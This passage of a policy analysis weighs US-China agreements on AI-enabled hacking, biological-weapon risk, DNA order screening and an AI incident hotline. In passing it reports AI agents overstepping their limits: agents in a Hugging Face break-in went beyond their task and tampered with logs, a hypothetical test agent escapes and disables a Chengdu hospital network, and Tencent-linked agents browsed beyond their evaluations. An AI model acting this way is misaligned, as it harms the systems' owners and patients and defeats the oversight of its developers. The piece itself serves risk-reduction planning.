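Beijing denies all this. China's computer virus response centre published several reports in 2024 claiming that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had privately linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning.

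China makes similar accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had hacked the centre that keeps China's standard time, which the country's banks, power grid and communications depend on. Washington rarely confirms or denies such claims. But Beijing's general complaint has some basis, since documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecom company Huawei.

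These records make a ban on espionage very unlikely. Each government spies to learn about the other's weapons and intentions, and neither could be confident that the other had stopped. A government that stopped would also lose one of its better ways of detecting the other's cheating. AI makes spying cheaper, which gives both a further reason to refuse.

### Why does attribution limit every promise?

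Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an attack. Investigators look for familiar tools, servers and working habits. AI agents could remove some of these clues, because they can operate at any hour and write new tools for each attack. In the Zero Energy test, the models built or repaired their own tools.

Identifying the model used in an attack wouldn't establish which government was responsible either. In the 2025 campaign, according to Anthropic, Chinese state hackers used Claude, an American model. Tracing an attack to an American or Chinese model therefore reveals almost nothing about whether that country's government was involved. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have records of what they asked it to do.

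A government that promises not to attack can break its word and deny it. Even if it keeps its word, it may lose the benefit of the promise, because a criminal or a stray agent can make it look guilty. The two sides can more easily check promises of visible action, such as sending a warning, answering a police request or making an arrest.

### Notice of accidental intrusions

At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, but notifying each other of accidental intrusions would be an obvious place to start. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, for example by shutting down a hospital.

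Triolo's trigger is better for preventing a crisis, because a break-in at a military network could be dangerous before it caused any damage. But that trigger could also produce many trivial notices. The governments could combine the two approaches by requiring notice of any break-in at a short list of sensitive systems, and of serious harm anywhere else.

A government would also have to make its explanation believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that neither government has an obvious way to convince the other that a break-in by stray AI agents was not an attack. A spy agency caught hacking could always blame a rogue AI agent. The best evidence of an accident would be a warning that arrived before the victim found the intruder, and proof that the company had shut the agent down.

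The Hugging Face break-in shows why this will sometimes be impossible. The victim knew before the developer did, and the agents had tampered with logs that investigators might have needed. OpenAI let METR and another outside group examine what happened, but Beijing may not trust American investigators. Even so, it would be much better than a week of silence if each side promised to warn the other promptly once a company knows, and to share enough records for the other to check the company's account.

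### Restraint towards hospitals and nuclear command

The United States and China already agreed in 2015, as part of a group of UN experts, that states should not intentionally damage infrastructure that serves the public. But this rule excludes little. By the American account, the Volt Typhoon hackers positioned themselves to do damage but have not yet done any, so Beijing could argue that it had not broken the rule even if it admitted the intrusions.

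Each side would give up very little by promising not to disrupt hospitals, since few military plans depend on shutting them down. The promise should cover only disruption, not theft, because medical records are useful to spies and neither government is likely to leave them alone. It could also commit each government to help the other when an attack shuts down a hospital, whoever was responsible, though it would not identify the attacker.

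Nuclear command systems are more important and more difficult. Sisson told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting these systems. An intruder who only wants to read messages looks much the same as one preparing to block a launch order, and a frightened government might decide to use its weapons while it still could. Both countries therefore have a strong interest in staying out of each other's systems. They also want early warning of an attack, and some of the networks that would provide it may also carry orders for conventional forces.

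The two governments might accept a narrower promise never to send an AI agent into each other's nuclear command networks, even if they refused to say anything about human spies. An agent might continue an operation that a person would stop because it looked dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face case went well beyond their task. Neither government could verify that the other was keeping the promise, but each would have a selfish reason to keep it, as with the promise to keep AI away from launch decisions.

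### Cooperation against criminals

Police cooperation has worked, at least briefly. The Washington Post reported that China arrested several hackers at American request shortly before Xi's 2015 visit. The two governments could restore the old arrangement for handling such requests and extend it to cases involving AI, such as one in which a company has closed an account because its user was planning attacks on banks.

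Cooperation is difficult because some suspects also work for the Chinese state. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and said the company sold stolen emails to Chinese security agencies for $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox. Beijing is unlikely to arrest its own suppliers, and Washington would be wary of sending evidence to the ministries that hire them. The two governments would probably begin with cases against gangs that steal from people in both countries.

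Both countries also benefit when developers fix flaws in shared software such as PHP, which runs websites in China and the United States. But neither government will share every flaw it knows about. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence services see the reports. The NSA keeps some of the flaws it finds for its own use. The two governments could still agree that when AI finds a serious flaw in software both countries use, their public cyber agencies will release the warning and the fix at the same time, so that neither country's hackers get a head start.

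## What could they agree on AI-enabled biological weapons?

The most promising agreement would commit each country to require its synthetic DNA suppliers to check what customers order and who they are. These checks would hinder an attacker regardless of which AI model had helped, and neither government would have to open its military laboratories or AI companies to the other. But American rules still don't cover buyers who take no federal money, so the United States would be asking China for more than it requires at home.

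### Beginners with chatbots and experts with design tools

A chatbot can explain technical papers and suggest why an experiment failed, help that a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. The fear is that many more people could then attempt an attack.

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures to propose new ones. Scientists use these tools to look for drugs and enzymes. An expert with bad intentions might use one to design something more harmful than any natural pathogen. A beginner who could not do the laboratory work would gain little from the design.

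A few large companies run the most capable chatbots and can monitor them for suspicious use, while university groups build many of the biological design tools and publish them for anyone to download. An attacker using either still needs physical material to make a weapon. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore treats DNA suppliers as one of the few points where a government can stop a dangerous design from being built.

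### Does AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a working laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

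The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
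| Rate the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference in the actual results is statistically significant. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The data fit anything from a slight hindrance (0.74 times) to a substantial benefit (2.62 times). So mid-2025 chatbots probably could not turn beginners into competent virologists, though they may have helped a little.

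The people with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. The models often gave them wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners have trouble recognising such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues made the task easier than a real attacker's by supplying an equipped laboratory and simplifying some of the work. But they gave participants only eight weeks, and four hours of training in how to use AI. A determined group might have far more time and training. They warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

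The models have also improved. SecureBio, an American non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and found that it outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. It also did well on longer tasks that it carried out as an agent, though those results were less conclusive. High scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence of uplift, since the models of 2025 also beat experts on some of them and still gave little help to the beginners in Boston.

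No comparable trial with 2026 models was known by early December. The Boston trial did not examine how much a design tool adds to what an expert can already do.

### What developers say about their own models

AI companies have had to decide without this evidence. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with basic training make known biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

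Each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether its models have reached them, so negotiators could not directly compare "reached" at one company with "not reached" at another.

Some evidence suggests that people have tried to misuse the models. In September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon, and Google reported a user who had tried to write a guide to making one, according to *Trump-Xi Summit* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening an organism, which vaccine developers also do. The reports don't show that any of these people could have built a weapon.

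### Do both governments fear the same attacker?

Bessent has said the talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. Neither government wants terrorists to have these capabilities, so biology looks like the easiest of the three subjects to agree on.

People who have negotiated with China are less sure. For ChinaTalk, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked former officials and participants in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics. Chemical, biological and similar threats came near the top when he combined feasibility with value. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. They agreed that cooperation on the other topics, including biology, would be valuable.

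Their caution makes sense when the subject is the governments' own laboratories rather than terrorists. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and both deny having any. Yet the State Department has for years raised concerns in its compliance reports about Chinese military research on toxins, and Beijing has repeatedly demanded explanations of American-funded laboratories abroad. Outsiders can't easily settle such claims, because the same tools are used for medicine and weapons and, as NTI notes, it is almost impossible to tell a user's intent from the use of a tool.

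Competition over AI could make this suspicion worse. Prominent Americans want to keep China away from the most powerful models, and NTI suggests that Beijing may start to wonder what Washington would do with such an advantage in biology. This prediction comes from political theory, and Chinese officials may not think this way. But the same theory predicts that Americans would become suspicious if they watched China build secretive AI laboratories for biology.

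### The dispute over Covid-19

In January 2025 the CIA said that it leaned towards a laboratory origin for Covid-19, but with low confidence. In April the White House put up a website that presents a laboratory leak in Wuhan as the true origin. Later that month China published a white paper suggesting the virus might have appeared in the United States first. A World Health Organization advisory group said in June that it could not settle the question, partly because China had not handed over data the group had requested.

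The dispute gives officials a reason to stay quiet. If a Chinese official told Washington about an unusual outbreak or a missing sample, the White House might later publish the report as proof of Chinese negligence. An American official who shared such information with Beijing would run the same risk.

Washington has also restricted the scientific contacts that an agreement might need. A US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that could make an organism more harmful or harder to treat. It also prohibits some collaborations with designated countries, institutions and people of concern, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Trump's May 2025 order on biological research had named China as an example of a country of concern. Nextgov's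 *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as counting foreign research without proper oversight among work too risky to pursue. American scientists who depend on federal grants may therefore hesitate to work with Chinese colleagues, even on defensive research.

### Why are threat assessments secret?

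A government that explains which biological attack it fears most reveals where its defences are weak and may give attackers ideas. American companies withhold such details even from the American public. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and called its review the first outside review of its kind.

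The two governments are unlikely to be more open with each other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials see AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, so they will presumably limit what their experts say.

### What do American rules require for DNA orders?

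Researchers order custom DNA from companies. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily under a common protocol from an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose own company screens its orders, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and complains that suppliers who skip the checks may win the business.

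The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding in April 2024. Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, records. They finished on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties:

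- People and institutions that take federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders with tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
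- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy.

Congress could close the gap. A bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own bill. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it in June, along with leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic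 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But on 12 November NTI was still hoping for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### What do Chinese rules cover?

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier work. It also bars individuals from buying equipment and biological materials on a government control list, and institutions that buy them must register the purchase so officials can trace it. Beijing could use these powers as a basis for screening DNA orders, but the law does not require suppliers to screen every one.

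The 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 asks developers to check a model's safety during training, but it is only guidance, as a China technology analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

China's binding AI rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms. A design tool that a university shares only with other scientists may fall outside these rules, although it could be more useful to an expert attacker than a public chatbot.

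### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It had 184 members in December 2022, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*. The treaty has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would expose secrets and still fail to catch violators. China has long called for binding verification and blames Washington for the lack of it.

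The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to set up a working group, partly to study how verification might work, before their next review conference in 2027. At the UN in September 2025, Trump promised to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work.

An AI system might search research papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden bioweapons programme. It would have as much trouble as a human analyst telling a vaccine project from a weapons project, and a false alarm could set off a diplomatic dispute. China would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data. The two countries could test the idea cheaply if they chose a set of public documents together, each ran its own software on them and compared the results.

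### Common standards for DNA orders

China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. That figure counts companies, not the amount of DNA they sell. American rules aren't enough on their own, because a customer whom American companies turned away could try a Chinese company, and vice versa.

NIST and the Commerce Department would act for the United States, and the ministries that oversee biotechnology would act for China. Suppliers in both countries would have to carry out the checks. The two governments could agree on the results they expect, such as the share of dangerous test orders a supplier must catch, without needing identical laws.

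Hopkins (2026) points out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the American market may spread some of these standards without any agreement. A Chinese company that wants to sell to federally funded American researchers will have to meet American requirements. But Chinese companies that sell only at home don't have this incentive, so an agreement with Beijing would matter most for them.

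The main risk is leaking what screening misses, because a detailed record of failed tests would help an attacker choose a supplier. Each government could keep its own list of dangerous sequences and share only overall scores, or both could let an outside organisation run the same tests. Checking screening would be much easier than checking human control of a drone, because a test order either gets past a supplier or doesn't.

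The standards would need regular revision. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), whose organisation funds work on DNA screening, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening may become less robust as AI and biotechnology advance. Gammack makes a similar point about AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble anything in a database of known threats.

### Warnings about suspicious customers

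The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security could warn each other when a customer who has failed checks in one country seems likely to try ordering in the other. The new American policy makes this more practical, because screeners will send flagged orders directly to the FBI. Many flagged orders will come from legitimate researchers, so the two agencies should share only cases that an investigation could not explain.

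A warning could expose a company's unreleased product or a defence laboratory's vaccine work. Either government might also misuse the arrangement, for example by reporting an exiled scientist as suspicious to find out where he works. To limit the damage, the sender could leave out the genetic sequence and give only the customer's name, business address and reason for concern. Even so, the FBI would hesitate to send a name to Chinese police without strong evidence of a planned attack. The arrangement would probably produce very few warnings, though one could be enough to stop an attack.

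### Safeguards on chatbots and design tools

Developers in both countries could promise to test chatbots for biological misuse before release and to train them to refuse clearly dangerous requests. Some Chinese companies would have to do more than others to meet this commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Kimi is an open-weight model, so users could also try to remove any safeguards it has.

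The two governments could publish matching expectations for AI models and have their own specialists run the tests. If they exchanged test questions or a model's answers, they might spread the knowledge they wanted to contain. Stating only that a model had passed would be safer, but the other side would have to trust it.

Refusals will also get harder to design. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that hostile tasks are becoming harder to distinguish from helpful ones as models become more capable. A strict filter would obstruct vaccine researchers, while a loose one would allow requests like the one Claude answered about weakening an organism.

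Design tools need different safeguards because many have no company monitoring their users. Developers can leave dangerous data out of training, as the makers of the American genome model Evo 2 did in 2025 with the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Public research funders in both countries could require a safety review before a grant-funded tool goes online. Neither country would have to show the other its tools, but a published list of the data left out of training could reveal what it considers most dangerous.

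### A joint statement under the Convention

The two foreign ministries could jointly confirm, at or before the 2027 review conference, that the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons that AI helped to design. The statement would reveal nothing secret, but it would change very little because the Convention already covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production".

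The Convention requires its members to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from making biological weapons. Washington and Beijing could make their statement more useful by adding that screening DNA orders is part of this duty. Other countries with DNA suppliers would then find it harder to do nothing. Washington might resist the addition until Congress has extended screening to private buyers.

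Older disputes could still keep the ministries from agreeing on a text. China would probably want it to call for binding verification, and the United States might want it to call for openness about outbreaks, which Beijing would read as a reference to Wuhan. The ministries would have the best chance of finishing if they left out both.

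## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The incident channel should let an official in one capital tell an official in the other, within hours, that an AI system has done damage and that its developer is trying to stop it. No public document describes how it will do this. The biggest gap on the American side is that AI companies have no general duty to tell the federal government when something has gone wrong, so officials may not learn of an incident in time to report it.

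At the New York talks in September, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) said the leaders would work out the details in Shenzhen. Bessent later listed the trip's achievements, but the remarks that The Straits Times published include no details of the channel.

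### A hypothetical: an American agent disables a Chinese hospital's network

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated hospital and has mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The agent finds a real hospital in Chengdu that runs the same software and disables its network. It is 1 a.m. on Saturday in Chengdu and 9 a.m. on Friday in California. Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. By breakfast in Chengdu, Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia, but the company hasn't noticed anything.

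For the channel to help, the company has to detect what its agent did and report it to Washington. Officials there have to judge how serious the incident is and send a message, and Beijing has to check that the message is genuine. Then both governments have to decide what to do.

### Who has to report an incident, and how quickly?

Detection depends almost entirely on the companies. They can record what their agents do, but OpenAI still took a week to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that some recent intrusions became public only because companies reported themselves. Chinese companies may be even less forthcoming. Kyle Chan told AFP that they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weaker abroad than their American rivals'.

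Once a company knows about an incident, its legal duties depend on where it operates.

| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
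| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state government | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Organisations that run networks in China | Regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure | One hour for serious incidents at critical infrastructure, four hours at most other networks |

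In the hypothetical, the Chengdu hospital would have to report within one or four hours, depending on whether regulators class it as critical infrastructure. The company in San Francisco might not have to report. California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If the hospital's staff kept every patient safe, the incident might fall outside all of these categories. If the company did report it, California could pass the report to the federal government but would not have to.

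The Chinese rules have the opposite gap. They require the organisation whose network is affected to report an incident, but may not require the AI's developer to do so. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the company's own network might be working normally, and the rules don't clearly require the company to tell anyone.

Beijing would therefore probably know about the attack in Chengdu before Washington did. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Al-Sayed goes further, arguing that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable. That is probably too strong, since a company that fears being blamed for an attack on China has its own reasons to call Washington, though a government shouldn't have to depend on the judgment of a company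 in that position.

One suggestion is to start with California. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state media, that federal cooperation might be slow but California could try things first (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). California has the AI companies and a working incident-reporting law. But the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign governments without Congress's consent, and Beijing would want an assurance about American intentions to come from Washington.

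### What counts as an incident?

The September texts do not define "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in AFP's preview of the November meeting whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A stolen model might not threaten anyone in the other country for months, while an intrusion could require a response the same night.

The phrase "national security event" does little to define which incidents qualify, because each government would decide that for itself. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, would cover the Chengdu case from the break-in, while Chan's trigger, serious physical or economic harm, would cover it only once the hospital's network failed.

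Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would have to handle these differently. A government can report an accident, but it won't announce an attack it has ordered and can't announce one it doesn't know about. Each government should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send notices. In the hypothetical, Beijing could send the addresses of the servers in Virginia and ask whether anyone in the United States was running a test on them. Washington could then find the company hours before the company noticed its mistake.

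Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree first on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. This would help, but it could take years. Each country already has a scale for ordinary cyber incidents. The Chinese measures use four levels, and American federal agencies use six. Officials could compare the two scales and choose the level on each that would require a notice, without creating a third scale.

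The two sides could also start from real cases. Chan proposed "selective sharing" at a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and then negotiate detailed disclosure rules. For example, officials could review the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions and say whether they would have expected a warning if the victim had been in their own country. They would probably learn more about each other's threshold from ten such cases than from a definition.

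### Who sits at each end?

Bessent and He have the authority to reassure each other, but neither can interpret an AI agent's logs, and either may be unavailable when an incident starts. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing centre, could provide them on the American side. In China, the national computer emergency response team already handles warnings about network attacks.

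Technical staff have the opposite weakness. A Chinese engineer may be unwilling to tell Americans anything in a crisis without approval from superiors, and getting it on a Saturday morning could take most of the day. The simplest remedy is to let the duty officer confirm that a message has arrived and say when a fuller answer will follow, without asking anyone first. Each side would also need a list of senior officials to wake and a rule about when to wake them that puts incidents affecting nuclear command first.

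The recipient of a message must be able to tell that it is genuine. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, and criminals or a third country might gain from sending a false confession. The two governments could give each other secret codes by hand, through their embassies, and use them to encrypt and sign written messages. The equipment would also have to be separate from ordinary government networks, since an AI agent that had broken into those networks might read or alter the warning about itself. As of early December, neither government had announced a duty desk, a system of codes or a telephone number.

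### How fast, and how much detail?

Yuyuan Tantian says the two sides must settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if someone fails to report. It also reports that people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been too short in September and specific questions would have to wait for November.

An early notice is more useful than a late one but more likely to be wrong. A sensible rule would require a short first message within a few hours of officials learning that a serious incident may be under way, and a fuller one once they understood it. China's domestic rules already separate an early report from a later account of causes and damage. The two governments would also have to require prompt reports from companies, because a three-hour limit that starts when US officials learn of an incident would achieve little if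 the company could wait 15 days to tell them.

The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments then negotiated a convention that requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The United States and China both joined it. The convention is a good model because a state can report an accident without admitting that it broke a rule.

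A notice about an AI incident would reveal more than a radiation reading does. If Washington explained exactly how the agent got into the hospital, Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw against American hospitals. If Beijing described the damage in full, it would expose weaknesses in its own networks. The company would also want to hide what its unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

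They could leave nearly all of it out of the first message. The Chengdu hospital needs to know whether the agent is still active, which addresses to block, how to restore its systems and whom to call. It doesn't need the model's name or test scores. The governments could also promise not to publish notices without the sender's consent, since a company would resist reporting incidents if it expected its admissions to appear on Chinese television.

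Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences is the least likely to succeed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He would see a penalty for late reporting as such a drift. An informal penalty is more likely, because a government that hides incidents will receive fewer warnings from the other.

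### Why does a bare denial persuade so little?

Suppose Washington truthfully answers Beijing's question about Chengdu by saying that the US government did not order the attack. Washington would probably say the same if it had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this difficulty about stray agents.

A denial achieves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, 10% of 1,000 such intrusions are accidents and the rest are deliberate attacks. Governments deny responsibility for 95% of the accidents and 50% of the attacks. A certain kind of evidence, described below, accompanies 95% of the accidents but only 5% of the attacks.

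| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All intrusions | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Intrusions followed by a denial | 95 | 450 | 95 ÷ 545, or about 17% |
| Intrusions with the evidence | 95 | 45 | 95 ÷ 140, or about 68% |

The denial raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident by only about seven percentage points, because so many attackers also deny responsibility. The evidence raises it much more because attackers rarely provide such evidence, but there is still nearly a one in three chance that the intrusion was an attack. The evidence would be less convincing in a crisis. If Beijing believed during a confrontation over Taiwan that only 1% of intrusions were accidents, the same evidence would raise the chance of an accident to about 16%.

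Evidence is this persuasive only if an attacker would lose something by giving it. An early warning is one example. Another is a working method for removing the agent and restoring the hospital's systems, because a spy agency that handed this over would be ending its own operation. Records showing that the agent also attacked American hospitals would help too. Companies could make records harder to forge by regularly depositing a digital fingerprint of their agents' logs with an outside organisation. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone later changes the log. However, once spy agencies knew what counted as proof, some would prepare it in advance, so the 5% might rise.

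The United States has already failed to convince China that an attack was an accident. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said the CIA had picked the wrong building, partly because its maps were outdated. Bill Clinton apologised, the US government paid compensation and the CIA dismissed an officer. Beijing never accepted the explanation, although much of the evidence pointed to a mistake.

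Chinese companies now face the same disbelief. In October 2026, security researchers reported a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other companies' models but said its review had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times. That finding may well be true, but in AFP's account, Tencent offered only its own review as proof.

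### What would each government do next?

If Beijing accepted that the Chengdu attack was probably an accident, it would still have to decide whether to block the American company, demand compensation or announce what had happened. Washington would want the agent shut down, and might need the company's help to do it. No published rule requires either side to wait for an answer before it retaliates.

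A short waiting period might be the channel's most valuable feature. Each government could promise to wait, say, 24 hours after sending a question before retaliating against or publicly blaming the other, unless an attack was still causing harm. Each could still defend its networks. The promise would be hard to keep if patients had died, and a real attacker could use the delay to hide evidence. But Beijing would lose little by waiting a day before accusing Washington over an attack on a hospital, and might avoid making an accusation it could not easily withdraw.

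### What made earlier hotlines useful?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed text, not voice calls as in popular films. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time for careful translation and avoided misunderstandings over tone. Each government delivered coding tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, so the messages could be encrypted without either side revealing its own secret codes.

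Operators tested the hotline every hour, partly with passages from literature, so they knew it worked when the leaders first needed it in a crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, the Soviets might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The hotline helped because Johnson's warning was about aircraft that the Soviets could see for themselves.

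The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with smaller dangers. Their crews had been racing across each other's paths and aiming weapons at each other. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their movements and stop simulating attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents, usually without publicity. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much of the relationship had broken down. They shared a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre without having to resolve the wider disputes between their governments.

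Al-Sayed examines a third model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow established in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short, formatted notices about matters such as arms control treaties. She thinks an AI version could make governments work out the technical and organisational details they have so far avoided. But the nuclear centres pass on what governments know about their own weapons, while most information about an AI incident would come from a company. She also worries that a channel between governments would obscure the developer's responsibility.

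The hotline and the nuclear centres had regular traffic, which a channel reserved for AI disasters would lack. Months might pass without a message, and the first one could reach someone who had never used the system. To keep the channel in use, the duty desks could exchange a test message every day and a list of publicly reported incidents every month. The daily tests would also show quickly if one side had stopped answering.

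### Why did calls to Beijing go unanswered?

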